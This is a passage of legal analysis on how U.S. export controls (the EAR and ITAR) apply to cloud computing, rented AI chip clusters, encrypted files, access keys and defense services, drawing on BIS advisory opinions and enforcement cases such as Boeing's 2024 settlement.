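Nationality is also a poor guide to who benefits. The company's San Jose office could give the work to a U.S. citizen or green card holder, and the same model would go to the same company. A Chinese doctoral student who uses a university's chips for a thesis on protein folding may have no connection to a Chinese company, yet the rule associates the student with China. If BIS extended the nationality test to computing time, it would burden many students and employees, and companies could avoid it by choosing who logs in. The chip rules for buyers instead depend on where a company is headquartered.

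BIS has combined the two approaches at least once, considering the employer as well as the employee. Its unenforced 2025 licence requirement for advanced model weights exempts deemed exports to permanent employees of companies headquartered in certain listed countries. The exemption covers staff who receive model weights, not customers who use chips.

A provider may not know who is using its machines in any case. An employer meets its staff and usually sees their passports and visas, and many of those who commented in 2005 said they relied on the visa system to screen people. A cloud provider typically knows the name on the account, how the customer pays, and the network addresses of the computers that connect. Several engineers may share one login, and a training job can run all night with nobody at a keyboard. The provider could ask for passports when it opens the account, but it would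 have difficulty making sure that the person who showed one was the person who logged in a month later. (The rule is easier to apply to the provider's own foreign administrators, whom BIS considered in an opinion of 2011.)

The purpose of the deemed-export rule is to stop people from carrying sensitive know-how out of the country in their heads. Nobody designed it to control computing time, so it would be odd to call it a failure for not doing so.

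The rule's history supports the reply. In 2006 BIS defended the rule's limits by citing the danger of copying, which a rental does not create. On this view the gap is in the regulations as a whole, and the 2005 comments suggest that extending the deemed-export rule would be an expensive way to close it.

It is less certain how well the rule serves its own purpose. The Advisory Committee counted only about 900 applications a year, and three companies had submitted 54 percent of those that BIS had recently processed. BIS approved about 85 percent and returned most of the rest without a decision. Over five years, it refused between one and nine a year. Only one violation had ever gone to trial. The low number of refusals might mean that companies do not apply when they expect to be refused, or that licence conditions deal with the risk. But the Inspector General had found in 2004 that BIS did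 not check on site whether companies followed those conditions.

These figures are nearly two decades old, and the rule may work better now. It at least lets BIS review a new Chinese employee's access to quantum technology before a company shares it, whereas the chip provisions don't let BIS review access to the H100's design while the employee is in the United States.

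## Computing power as a service: the BIS opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

In January 2009 BIS told a cloud provider in an advisory opinion that renting out computing power is not subject to the EAR. In such opinions, the bureau explains how its rules apply to facts a company has described. The 2009 opinion is the main official support for the view that the Shenzhen company's rental needs no licence. BIS issued two more opinions on cloud computing, one in 2011 on providers' foreign staff and one in 2014 on software that customers use without downloading it. All three predate the controls on AI chips.

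### The letter of January 2009

The provider, which BIS did not name, had asked about "grid" and "cloud" computing, in which customers store data or run programs on a company's machines over the internet. The provider said customers needed no special expertise and any software they had to download was generally open source. It also said it could not see which application a customer was running.

BIS (2009) concluded that the service is not subject to the EAR if the provider transfers no controlled software or technology, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". This conclusion covers only computing time. A provider that sends a customer software subject to the EAR is exporting the software. Unpublished manuals, instructions and consulting on how to use the machines count as technology subject to the EAR.

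BIS added that some services need a licence even though they are outside the EAR in this sense. Under § 744.6, a U.S. person needed one for any service that the person knew would directly assist missile work in or by certain countries, including China, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. A provider that can't see its customers' programs will seldom have that awareness, but one whose customer describes a missile project in a support request does. Training a language model was not on the list of restricted activities. (BIS has since added to the restrictions on U.S. persons.)

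The provider also asked whether it was the exporter of the results a customer computed and downloaded. The EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States with the authority to control sending an item abroad, and they tie that authority to whoever receives the primary benefit of the transaction. BIS reasoned that the customer benefits most from downloading its own results, so the provider is not the exporter unless it acts as the foreign customer's agent. But a customer outside the United States can't be the exporter either, because the definition requires someone inside the country.

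As a result, when the engineer in Shenzhen downloads the trained model from Virginia, an item leaves the United States but nobody is its exporter. If the company's San Jose office sends the model home instead, someone in the United States can be the exporter. The difference has no practical effect on this model, which needs no licence, but it would matter for a file that needed one. The law firm Nixon Peabody considered a case in which a U.S. company stores controlled data on a U.S. provider's cloud and a third party in India downloads it. The firm expected the government to hold the company that stored the data responsible.

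Finally, the provider asked whether it had to check customers' nationality. BIS said no, because the service is not subject to the EAR. If a provider knows that a user will be involved in missile work, it should consider where the user is. The user's nationality still doesn't matter, because the missile rule covers work in or by a listed country, not that country's citizens living elsewhere.

The letter ends with a reminder that the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which runs U.S. economic sanctions, may require a licence for services to some places and people. A provider that checks only the EAR could therefore violate the sanctions by renting computing time to a customer in Iran.

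### A rule against "computational" access

One of the provider's five questions concerned a rule that did restrict remote use. License Exception APP lets exporters send high-performance computers without a licence to many countries, but not to China. APP stands for "adjusted peak performance", a measure of computing speed that BIS adopted in April 2006, when it also renamed the exception (Federal Register, 2006).

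That year, BIS's *15 C.F.R. § 740.7 Computers (APP)* barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from accessing these computers "either physically or computationally". Some commercial recipients only had to deny these nationals "user-accessible programmability". The phrase seems to separate people who use a program already on the machine from people who can run their own. If the rule had covered Chinese nationals, the Shenzhen company's engineer would have been in the second group, because the engineer uploads a training program.

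The EAR already restricted remote use in 2009, though they did not classify it as an export. The restriction was a condition of shipping a computer abroad without a licence, and it applied after the computer arrived. It did not apply to a computer that had never left the United States.

The provider argued that the condition could not work in a cloud. Some of its machines might have been shipped under the exception and others not, and its software assigned each job to whichever machine was free, so nobody could tell whether a particular user had reached a restricted one. BIS agreed in part. The condition still applied to a computer exported to a cloud provider under the exception, even though the provider would use it for a service outside the EAR. But BIS said that the condition was meant for individual systems where access can be identified, and that it did not apply where a customer might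 use several machines at once and access to any one of them could not be distinguished.

BIS's reason was that enforcing the condition across a shared pool would have restricted machines unrelated to the exception. However, BIS could have told providers to keep the restricted machines in a separate pool. Its answer left providers that could tell their machines apart with more duties than those that could not.

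BIS deleted the condition 17 months later. It explained in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations Based Upon a Systematic Review* (2010) that the paragraph referred to a supplement that no longer existed, and that restricting physical access to the rooms housing a computer was "no longer necessary" in a distributed computing environment. It gave no separate reason for dropping the limit on computational access, the part that mattered to cloud customers. Perhaps BIS thought the 2009 opinion had left that limit with little practical effect.

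The paragraph was still blank in the text on BIS's website in November 2025, so the exception no longer limits who may use these computers. The next paragraph still forbids releasing the computers' technology and source code to nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria.

### Foreign administrators and hosted software

The 2011 opinion dealt with network administrators who are foreign nationals. When a customer stores controlled technology, such as a chip design, on a provider's servers in the United States, such an administrator there may see it while monitoring the system. BIS concluded that the provider does not make a deemed export in this case, because it is not an "exporter".

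Clif Burns objected to this logic in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011). He argued that someone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology is a deemed exporter without being an ordinary one, which is why the rule uses the word "deemed". The objection is a good one, because the definition of "exporter" that BIS used in 2009 is about sending items out of the country, and in a deemed export nothing leaves the country. If BIS applied the definition consistently, nobody could make a deemed export.

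BIS also did not identify who would be responsible if the administrator's access did amount to an export. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), another law firm, concluded that it would be the customer, because the provider is excused and administrators can't export technology to themselves. Yet the customer typically doesn't know where the servers are or which countries the provider's staff come from. Nixon Peabody advised customers to negotiate contract terms that keep unauthorized foreign staff away from controlled files, but warned that no such term would shift legal responsibility to the provider.

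The 2011 opinion covers only what customers put on the servers. As the lawyer DeButts points out, a foreign employee's access to other controlled technology can still require a licence. If the provider in Virginia has a confidential H100 design document and a Chinese administrator reads it, the provider would have to rely on the exemption for deemed exports in the chip rules, not on the 2011 opinion.

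In 2014 a company asked BIS about "cloud-based storefronts", now called software as a service, where customers use an application on a server instead of downloading it. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) followed the bureau's 2009 reasoning. The foreign user sends data to a U.S. server and gets processed data back, so "there is no export of software", although there may be an export of technology. The company had asked about the use of certain restricted encryption programs by governments outside a favored group of countries. BIS found no basis for requiring a license when those governments used the software on a server in the United States.

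BIS then considered a storefront abroad. A company could send the software under a licence exception to a private firm in most countries to set up a storefront there. BIS wrote that no reexport would take place if government users then ran the software on that firm's server. This is the closest example in the three opinions to the rental in Johor. In both cases, an item lawfully reaches a foreign company, and someone the exporter could not have sent it to on the same terms uses it over a network. The example is about software, but a chip that stays in its rack seems an easier case, since a user can't download it.

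### Is renting really not exporting?

In these opinions, BIS reasoned that renting out a computer is not an export because only items can be exported and a service is not an item.

A service is by definition not an item, but it can include one. BIS counted consulting and instruction as technology in 2009, so a provider who reads a controlled manual aloud on a support call is still supplying controlled technology. The premise that a service is not an item holds only for the machine time itself. It also depends on how the EAR are written. The sanctions regulations restrict services directly, as do the ITAR when the service relates to weapons.

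The claim that only items can be exported closely follows the definition of "export", but the EAR can restrict more than exports. The limits on U.S. persons applied to services in 2009, and License Exception APP restricted the use of computers that had already arrived abroad. BIS wrote that computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", but its next answer said that § 744.6 restricts providers of it. The first statement can therefore only have meant that the service is not an item within the general scope of the regulations.

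The conclusion is sound for the rental in Virginia, as long as the machine stays with the provider. But a rental can still involve an export. If the provider shipped the 125 servers to Shenzhen on a 90-day lease, the shipment would be an export regardless of who owned them.

The answer for Johor is less certain, because since 2016 a change of end user within a foreign country has been enough to count as an in-country transfer. None of the opinions addresses whether a new cloud customer is a new end user of the machines, and all of them predate the current wording. The 2014 remark about storefronts abroad suggests that BIS did not then see the remote user as receiving the item, but that remark was about reexports, not in-country transfers.

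Critics accept that the opinions fit the definitions but object to the result. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of a foreign user who runs Adobe Photoshop on a U.S. server. That user can do everything a user with a downloaded copy can, apart from a slight delay on a poor connection. The blog calls BIS's approach "literalist" because it treats software as exported when a disk or signal carrying the code crosses a border, but not when someone abroad uses it remotely.

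The reply is that the definitions depend on transfer, which gives the recipient abilities that use does not. Someone with a copy of a program can duplicate it, pass it on and keep running it after the seller objects. This is a good reason to treat transfer and use differently if the government is worried about losing control of the item, but a weaker one if it is worried about what the user will produce with the item.

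Another argument for the literal reading is that it gives providers certainty. A provider knows whether it has sent someone a file, but it would find it much harder to decide whether a customer's access was "equivalent" to owning a machine, and the answer might change with connection speed. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits the 2014 opinion with letting the hosted-software industry grow quickly, because companies did not have to examine each customer interaction as a possible export.

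### How much weight the opinions carry

An advisory opinion explains the regulations but can't amend them. BIS ended the 2009 letter by saying that it had relied on the requester's account and that different facts might lead to different obligations. As Latham & Watkins observe, the three opinions are specific to their facts, deal with providers, not users, and were never meant to be a complete set of rules for the cloud.

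Advisory opinions also can't settle which department has jurisdiction over an item. BIS (2010) amended the EAR to clarify that nobody may rely on one as a government determination that an item falls under the EAR rather than another agency's rules. A provider that hosts missile designs therefore can't cite the 2009 letter to show that the ITAR don't apply.

Still, BIS published the opinions as guidance of general interest, and all three remained on the list on its website in December 2020. BIS had marked an unrelated opinion on that list as superseded, but none of these three.

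When BIS issued its October 2023 chip rule, it did not reject its earlier opinions. According to *Does letting someone use a GPU over the network count* (Hamamoto, 2026), a column for a Japanese compliance-software company, a commenter warned that rented computing could undermine the controls on supercomputers and asked BIS to clarify its position in light of the 2009 and 2011 opinions. BIS replied that it was "also concerned" about China's use of rented computing and was still evaluating a regulatory response. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) notes that the rule did not restrict infrastructure providers but asked for comments on possible restrictions. BIS did not say that the opinions were right, but it would have had less reason to look for a new rule if it had thought the existing ones already covered rentals.

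Trade groups then used the opinions to argue against new controls. BSA, which represents software companies, cited them as the bureau's historical position (BSA, 2023). According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Hold off on Cloud Export Controls, Clarify Chip Rules* (2024), BSA and the National Foreign Trade Council said that controls on cloud services would contradict BIS's past advice. This argument is weak as a challenge to BIS's power to write a new rule, since advice about an old rule doesn't bind the agency to keep it. It is stronger as a complaint about fairness, because companies had designed their compliance programs around a letter advising that they didn't need to ask where customers came from, and would need time and money to start asking.

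Hamamoto reported in October 2026 that BIS had not withdrawn the 2009 opinion. A month later, BIS's rule on data centers limited how far providers can rely on it.

### A dedicated cluster of AI chips

The caveat about facts matters because renting 1,000 H100s for one training run differs in several ways from the service the provider described in 2008.

| | The service BIS considered in 2009 | The Shenzhen company's rental |
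|---|---|---|
| Machines | In a grid, loosely connected, sometimes of different kinds and in different places | 1,000 identical chips in one building |
| How customers get them | Software finds whatever is free | The provider reserves the same 125 servers for 90 days |
| What runs on them | "Pre-determined programs" that the provider can't see | The customer's own training program; the provider knows at least the size and length of the job |
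| Expertise | None needed | Specialist engineers, who may need technical support |

None of this affects the first answer in the 2009 letter. Providers of dedicated clusters, like providers of shared ones, do not ship or transmit hardware to the customer, whether the cluster has ten chips or 10,000. The answer on nationality follows from the first answer, so it also still holds.

The answer on weapons work depends more on the facts, specifically on what the provider knows. A provider that spends weeks helping one large customer with a failing job will probably learn more than one that sells spare capacity to thousands of strangers.

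BIS's answer on License Exception APP, however, would not excuse the provider of a dedicated cluster from the access limit. BIS excused providers only where nobody could tell which machines a customer was using, and the provider of a dedicated cluster can list them by serial number. That limit no longer exists, but BIS wrote in the same answer that similar access conditions in an individual licence would also bind a cloud provider. If BIS had licensed the chips in Johor on condition that Chinese companies not use them over a network, the provider could not cite the 2009 letter as a reason to ignore the condition, because it would know which chips the Shenzhen company was using.

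## Controlled files in the cloud: encryption, keys and administrators

Letting someone abroad open a controlled file on a server can be an export, even though letting a foreign customer use the server does not export the server itself. Storing a controlled file in the cloud can also export it, because providers often keep copies in several countries in case one data center fails. Sending an unencrypted controlled drawing from Virginia to Ireland is an export even if nobody in Ireland looks at it. BIS's exception for encrypted files took effect in September 2016, and the State Department's took effect in March 2020.

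### What the encryption exceptions require

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. Under BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export if the file meets four conditions. The ITAR sets nearly the same conditions for technical data in eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*.

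The exception covers only unclassified files, so a company can't use it to move a classified design through a public cloud, however strong the encryption.

The file must also stay encrypted end to end, from the sender to the intended recipient, and nobody may give a third party the means to decrypt it. The sender and the recipient can be the same person, so an engineer who stores a drawing abroad and later retrieves it can qualify. A large company can encrypt files at the edge of its own network (the "security boundary" in the rules) instead of on each laptop. BIS requires this boundary to lie within one country, so the file must be encrypted before it crosses any border, even when a provider is only moving it between its own data centers.

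Several commenters asked the State Department to let service providers decrypt files in transit, for example to run anti-virus software or a spell-check. The department refused in the notice that created its exception, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2019).

The end-to-end condition makes the exception more useful for storage than for computing. To simulate a part shown in a drawing, a server ordinarily has to decrypt the drawing, and the provider's machines then hold both the file and the key. Many storage services also manage keys for their customers. BIS describes a third party as someone outside the security boundary, so a customer might argue that a provider's servers in the same country are inside it, but keeping the only key is safer.

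The encryption must meet the federal standard FIPS 140-2 or its successors, and the company must follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology on matters such as key management. Both agencies accept alternatives. The EAR require an alternative to be "equally or more effective", while the ITAR require at least 128 bits of security strength, meaning an attacker would need roughly 2<sup>128</sup> attempts to break it. The State Department declined to accept tokenization, which replaces words or parts of a drawing with random stand-ins, because it had no comparable standard to refer to.

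The last condition is that nobody intentionally stores the file in a D:5 country under the EAR, or in a country listed in § 126.1 of the ITAR. China is on both lists. Data passing through China on the internet doesn't count as stored there, but the State Department warned that long-term storage on an email server does. Under the ITAR, a file also doesn't qualify if it is sent to a person in a listed country or sent from one. This rules out an encrypted missile drawing that a customer uploads from Shenzhen to Virginia.

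Several commenters wanted protection for cloud customers whose providers had promised by contract not to store files in those countries. The State Department also refused this request and said it would review possible violations case by case. A customer whose provider breaks such a promise can still point to the word "intentionally", but the department might not accept that argument.

### Keys and passwords

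The exception would be easy to abuse if a company could freely send an encrypted file and then its password. Both sets of rules therefore control *access information*, which lets someone reach encrypted technology, software or technical data in unencrypted form. Their examples are decryption keys, network access codes and passwords.

BIS originally proposed to define the release of a key as an export. Commenters worried that this would make keys themselves controlled items, causing trouble for companies that store and send keys separately from the data. The final rule, § 734.19, instead bases the licence requirement for a key on what the key unlocks. In the text that JD Supra reproduces, anyone who would need a licence to transfer the technology or software needs a comparable one to transfer the key if they know that an unlicensed release would result.

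The licence requirement for causing a release applies whether or not the person who uses the key knew the file was controlled. In BIS's example of a hacked database, the hacker causes the release, not the unwitting company that stored the technology. The company would be liable if it conspired with the hacker, or put the technology in the database knowing what the hacker would do.

The State Department rejected requests to adopt BIS's knowledge test. Under the ITAR, a company needs authorization to release technical data before it gives a foreign person a key that could decrypt it. Providing the key without that authorization is a violation even if the recipient never uses the key, although providing it is not itself an export. If the recipient does decrypt the data, there may be a second violation. The ITAR also count decrypting technical data abroad as a release, even when a U.S. citizen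 does it alone, though an exemption covers most such cases.

In September 2023 BIS added a note to the EAR explaining that, for the rule on access information, a release of software includes object code. The EAR's definition of release leaves out object code, so a company might otherwise have argued that providing the key to an encrypted compiled program released nothing. BIS also added a cross-reference between the rule and the definition. BIS's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2023) called this a technical correction, on the ground that the definition of software already included both source code and object code. Benesch's *Export Controls Evolving for Infosec Threats to Cloud, SaaS, IaaS, AI Platforms* (2024), a law firm article, nevertheless advised infrastructure providers to pay special attention to the change.

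The change probably makes little difference to an ordinary rental, because a password that lets a customer run a program on someone else's server doesn't normally give the customer an unencrypted copy of the program. The Shenzhen company's login opens its account and its own files, and the chips it uses through that login are neither technology nor software. The provider would have a problem if the same password unlocked an encrypted design file that someone had left on the rented servers.

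### Permission to open a file, and opening it

Many people in a company have permission to open documents they never look at. If permission alone counted as a release, a foreign administrator with broad access rights could put the company in violation for every controlled file on the system.

The State Department long took roughly this view. According to the law firm Steptoe, it treated a foreign person's theoretical access to technical data as an export. In June 2016 BIS took the opposite view of nearly identical wording. *Export Control Reform Offers Revisions to Key Terms*, a commentary from the law firm Akin Gump, pointed out the apparent conflict. That September the State Department confirmed that theoretical or potential access is not a release, but that a release occurs once a foreign person actually accesses the data.

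The agencies still differ on who is responsible. BIS mainly holds the person who used the password responsible. The State Department wrote that whoever provided the access is an exporter for that release, although it would weigh the relative culpability of everyone involved. An employer that carelessly gives foreign staff too much access therefore faces more legal risk under the ITAR than under BIS's rules.

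The State Department's 2019 rules on keys make it harder to apply its position that an unused permission is not a release. Giving someone a key can be a violation even if the key is never used, and the ITAR's definition of release now includes using a key to "cause or enable" a foreign person to access, view or possess unencrypted data. Suppose an American employee decrypts a drawing into a shared folder that foreign colleagues can open. Read literally, the definition may cover the employee's act before any of them looks, although the department's 2016 statement suggests that no release has occurred yet. BIS used a similar phrase, "cause or permit", in its draft, but changed it to "result in" after five commenters said it was inconsistent with the principle that an export has to actually occur.

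Companies also need a record of every time someone opens or copies a controlled file, so they can show that an administrator who had permission to access the file never did. Without such records, a company may be unable to tell whether it has a violation to report.

### A missile drawing in Ireland

Suppose a U.S. manufacturer stores an unclassified drawing of a missile component on a cloud provider's server in Ireland. An engineer in Ohio encrypts the drawing to the required standard, uploads it and keeps the only key. One of the provider's administrators, an Indian citizen working in India, can copy, move or delete the encrypted file. Neither Ireland nor India is on the § 126.1 list, and the manufacturer has no authorization to share the drawing with the administrator.

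No export has occurred so far, because the upload meets the conditions of the exception and, under § 120.54, the ability to access properly encrypted data is not a release. The administrator could also copy the encrypted file to a server in India, but deliberately copying it to a server in China would violate the location condition.

Now suppose the file becomes corrupted, the administrator offers to repair it, and the engineer emails the administrator the key. The email is already a violation, because the manufacturer needed authorization to send the key. When the administrator opens the drawing, an unauthorized release also occurs. The State Department wrote in 2019 that if an unauthorized person decrypts the data, it was never secured end to end, so "the original transmission was a controlled event". The upload to Ireland, which looked lawful at the time, would also be an unauthorized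 export.

The EAR would apply instead if the drawing showed a controlled commercial part. In the table, sending this second drawing to India is assumed to require a licence that nobody has.

| Event | Missile drawing (ITAR) | Commercial drawing (EAR) |
|---|---|---|
| The administrator can copy the encrypted file but has no key | No release | No release |
| The engineer sends the key, and the administrator doesn't use it | Violation by the manufacturer | Violation only if the engineer knew that a release would result |
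| The administrator opens the drawing | Unauthorized release, for which the manufacturer is an exporter | Unauthorized release by the administrator; the manufacturer is also liable if the engineer knew |

BIS's 2011 opinion on foreign administrators would not protect anyone in the missile case. It interprets the EAR, and the State Department has said that exporters should not rely on another agency's guidance to interpret the ITAR.

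### Enforcement: Boeing and the cases of 2026

Boeing agreed to a $51 million penalty in February 2024 to settle 199 alleged ITAR violations, according to the US Department of State's *U.S. Department of State Concludes $51 Million Settlement Resolving Export Violations* (2024). Of those charges, 105 concerned people overseas who had downloaded files from the Boeing Library System, the company's digital store of technical documents.

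According to the US Department of State's *Proposed Charging Letter*, three Chinese employees at Boeing sites in China downloaded controlled technical data 25 times between 2013 and 2017. The files related to aircraft such as the F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters and to two air-launched missiles. Between 2013 and 2018, foreign employees and contractors in 18 other countries, including Russia, made another 80 unauthorized downloads. For technical reasons, Boeing could not determine where one of the documents was downloaded. The government concluded that some of the exports to China had harmed national security.

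The department charged Boeing with exporting the files, although Boeing's employees and contractors had downloaded them. This fits the department's view that whoever provides the access is an exporter. The department based these charges on actual downloads, not on how many foreign employees could have used the library.

*Sky-High Penalty* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, explains that Boeing had disclosed all of the violations itself and settled without admitting or denying them. The department suspended $24 million of the penalty on condition that Boeing spend the money on compliance. Among other measures, Boeing had to train all employees in the rules for transmitting technical data electronically. The settlement also covered misclassified hardware, breaches of licence conditions and five export licences that a subsidiary's employee had fabricated, so the penalty per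 download can't be calculated.

The State Department has since penalized other companies over technical data sent to China. In August 2026, BAE Systems' U.S. subsidiary agreed to a $36 million penalty for 104 charged violations, 38 of them unauthorized exports of technical data to China (Lester, 2026, *BAE Systems’ US subsidiary agrees $36 million ITAR settlement*). The company had disclosed all but one of the violations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (*$36 million penalty for export violations*). Earlier in the year, another U.S. company agreed to a penalty of the same size for 116 violations, which also included exports of technical data to China (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *$36 million penalty compliance measures imposed for export violations*). These accounts do not describe how the data reached China, so the Boeing case is better evidence of how the department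 treats remote downloads.

### One drawing and thousands of chips

An employer can break the law if an employee in China opens a single controlled drawing over a network, because the drawing reaches the employee. Yet for years a company in Shenzhen could run a commercial training job on thousands of H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence for its use of the chips, because the chips stayed with the provider.

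That difference matters for keeping control of an item, but it does not show how much harm its use can do. An old drawing of a minor part may be of little value to a foreign military, while a few months on a large cluster can produce the kind of AI model that the chip controls are meant to prevent.

The rules on access information also show that a login can be regulated. Both agencies already require companies to consider who receives a password and what it opens, but the rules apply only where the password opens information that would itself need authorization to send. The password to a rented cluster lets the customer use a machine, and neither agency's rule on access information covers that.

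## Defense services: how far the ITAR reaches help and use

The ITAR can apply to a chip rental even if the customer receives no controlled file or password, because the State Department regulates both weapons and help with them. The EAR restrict help only for particular purposes, such as missile work. Under the ITAR, help with any defense article can be a defense service, and a U.S. company needs permission to provide a defense service to a foreign person.

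### What counts as a defense service

Under § 120.32 of the ITAR, as in force in June 2026 and reproduced in eCFR's *Defense service*, a company provides a defense service if it helps or trains a foreign person to design, develop, make, test, repair, modify, operate or use a defense article. Giving a foreign person technical data is also a defense service, and so is training a foreign military force, whether a regular army or a militia. The foreign person can be in the United States or abroad.

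Even public information can become part of a defense service if someone uses it to train or aid a foreign military unit, according to Brown University's *Defense Services*, a page of advice for faculty. A professor could therefore be free to publish a lecture on sonar but need permission to teach it to a foreign navy.

Companies usually get permission to provide defense services through a technical assistance agreement, a contract with the foreign customer that the State Department approves. CustomsMobile's *Exemptions for training and military service* reproduces an exception for training in the basic operation and maintenance of a defense article that the customer lawfully received. The exception does not cover training in more advanced maintenance.

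The rules also apply to Americans working abroad. WorldECR (2020), a trade journal, reported that DDTC had published 14 answers to common questions about such work, including when it needs authorization. An American engineer employed by a data center in Johor may therefore need authorization to help a customer there with work on a weapon.

### Why AI chips are not defense articles

If H100 chips were on the Munitions List, a provider that let the Shenzhen company use 1,000 of them would arguably be assisting in the "use" of a defense article. The rental could then need permission regardless of what the company did with the chips.

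The H100 is a commercial product that the U.S. Munitions List does not name. The list also covers many parts that are "specially designed" for military equipment, but that test depends mainly on what the developer made a part for, and it generally excludes parts already in production for civilian equipment. Renting H100s to a foreign army doesn't make them defense articles. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) accordingly restricts remote access by amending the EAR, not the ITAR.

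The list includes some computing equipment. One entry covers electronic systems and software "specially designed for intelligence purposes" that collect or analyze signals, so renting out a machine built to process intercepted radio signals could be a defense service. The US Department of State added the reference to software because exporters might have read an earlier version as excluding programs for analyzing intelligence. In August 2026 it extended the current wording for two more years.

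The State Department (2024) wrote that the ITAR already regulate the repair of a commercial part inside a defense article. A technician may need permission to replace an H100, a commercial chip, in a foreign military radar, but does not need it to replace the same chip in a data center.

Whether the ITAR applies to the use of an ordinary cluster depends on the customer's work and any help or software the provider adds. The Shenzhen company's language model is not a defense article, so the provider's staff can help train it without performing a defense service, as long as the model is not meant for a weapon or an intelligence system.

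### Renting chips to a missile maker

Suppose a foreign military contractor rents the cluster in Virginia to design a missile. The provider keeps the machines running, and its staff never see the contractor's files.

On a literal reading, this is arguably a defense service. A missile is a defense article, and the computing time helps the contractor design it. Section 120.32 neither defines "assistance" nor requires the provider to know about the missile.

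But on that reading, the contractor's landlord and electricity supplier would be providing defense services too. The State Department also wrote in 2024 that "the mere act of exporting" a commodity or software is not a defense service. If selling the chips to the contractor is not a defense service, it would be strange if renting them out were.

The comparison with a sale is imperfect, because a company that exports chips has to follow Commerce's licensing rules. A rental in Virginia is not an export of the chips under BIS's opinions, so treating it like a sale could leave it outside both sets of rules. Even so, the narrower reading of "assistance" seems more likely to be right. Neither § 120.32 nor the 2024 notice settles the point, and a provider that knows about the missile would have good reason to ask DDTC. (It would also have to check the EAR's separate restrictions on U.S. persons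 who support missile work.)

### When the provider's engineers help with a targeting model

However, the provider is very likely performing a defense service if the contractor is training a model to help the missile recognise targets and the provider's engineers adjust the training data and settings to improve the model. The engineers are then helping a foreign person develop and test part of a weapon, even if they use only published methods and give the contractor no documents.

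If the contractor is Chinese, the provider has little chance of getting permission, because China is on the ITAR's list of countries for which the State Department generally denies applications. The department removed Syria from that list on October 1, 2026, and now reviews applications for it case by case, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

Routine support is harder to classify. Replacing a failed server is maintenance of commercial equipment, but rewriting the contractor's code to make the targeting model train twice as fast looks more like help with the weapon. The engineer might not know what the model is for, and the definition has no exception for that. A provider can reduce the risk by limiting support to the hardware, or by asking about the model's purpose before its engineers open the code.

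The engineers' nationality and location also matter. In its 2024 notice, the State Department described its proposed intelligence controls as covering U.S. persons and foreign persons in the United States. Under that approach, Malaysian engineers working for a Malaysian provider in Johor are probably free to give the same help, unless they use U.S. technical data or an American colleague takes part.

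### Running controlled software without downloading it

Suppose a U.S. company hosts a program that simulates a missile's flight, and the program is on the Munitions List. A foreign engineer runs it through a web browser and never receives a copy.

Under BIS's 2014 opinion, this would not be an export of the software, but that opinion covers only the EAR. Under the ITAR, compiled programs can be technical data. The ITAR definition of release, as reproduced by JD Supra, includes using a password to let a foreign person "access, view, or possess" technical data in unencrypted form.

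The engineer neither views nor possesses the program's code, so the question is whether running the program counts as access. The regulation lists access separately from viewing and possessing, which suggests that it covers something more, and running a program is an obvious candidate. However, "access" could mean only the ability to reach the code.

Even without a release of the program, the company may be providing a defense service, because the program is a defense article and the company is helping a foreign person use it. If the simulation shows how a change to the fins would extend the missile's range, that finding may also be technical data, and sending it abroad would then be an export.

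The ITAR's encryption exception does not help the company because the server has to decrypt the program to run it. The exception also requires the intended recipient to be the sender, a U.S. person in the United States, or someone who already has authorization. Section 120.32 does not mention hosted software, but the company has little basis for offering this program to foreigners without authorization.

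### An AI model that answers questions about a weapon

A foreign user might ask a U.S. company's general-purpose AI model how to extend a missile's range. An answer that repeats a published textbook is not technical data, because the textbook is in the public domain. But if the model reproduces a controlled drawing from its training data, the answer may well be technical data, and sending it to the user would be an export.

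The outcome is less clear if the model works out a solution that nobody has published. The solution would not be in the public domain, and a missile maker might need it for a design. The definition of technical data depends on what information is for, so the lack of a human author may not matter. However, the company might not know that its model had produced the solution.

The model's answer could also count as assistance even if it contains no technical data. A consultant who answered a foreign missile maker's questions would probably be providing a defense service. Like the consultant, and unlike a textbook, the model fits its answers to the user's problem. But the company offers the same model to everyone and has not chosen to help this user.

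If the user is a soldier, the rule on military training may apply. It covers "military advice", informal instruction, educational publications and "media of all kinds". Read literally, that could include a chatbot's answers to a foreign unit. But the company may be unable to tell that the user is a soldier. Nor does § 120.32 or the wording proposed in 2024 settle whether a company "furnishes" assistance when its model answers automatically. The argument that the company is providing a defense service is much stronger if it adapts the model for a foreign defense ministry, because it then knows who the customer is and what the work is for.

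### The 2024 proposal

In July 2024 the State Department proposed to revise the definition of "defense service", mainly to cover intelligence and military help that involves no defense article. It argued that such help can give a foreign government as much of an advantage as equipment does.

| Kind of help | Text in force in June 2026 | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a defense article | Covers assistance, including training | Also names consulting, and help in disabling or degrading the article |
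| Supplying technical data | A defense service | No longer listed, because the rules on exports already cover it |
| Help to foreign forces | Covers military training, including advice | Also covers organising forces and planning, leading or evaluating operations |
| Help to foreign intelligence | No separate entry | Covers paid help to a foreign government, unit or force, or its proxy or agent |

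"Paid" has a broad meaning here, since compensation could include lodging or political favors. The department wanted to exclude hobbyists, such as people who comment online on public satellite images of the war in Ukraine.

The intelligence entry has an exception for information technology services that support ordinary business activities. The department's explanation mentions cloud infrastructure, including remote data centers. A provider could therefore host a foreign intelligence agency's payroll system. The provider probably could not rely on the exception to rent the agency 1,000 H100s for analyzing intercepted calls, because that is not an ordinary business activity.

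The exception does not cover help with defense articles, so it would not settle whether the missile maker's rental is a defense service. But it suggests the department thought some cloud services might otherwise fall under the intelligence entry.

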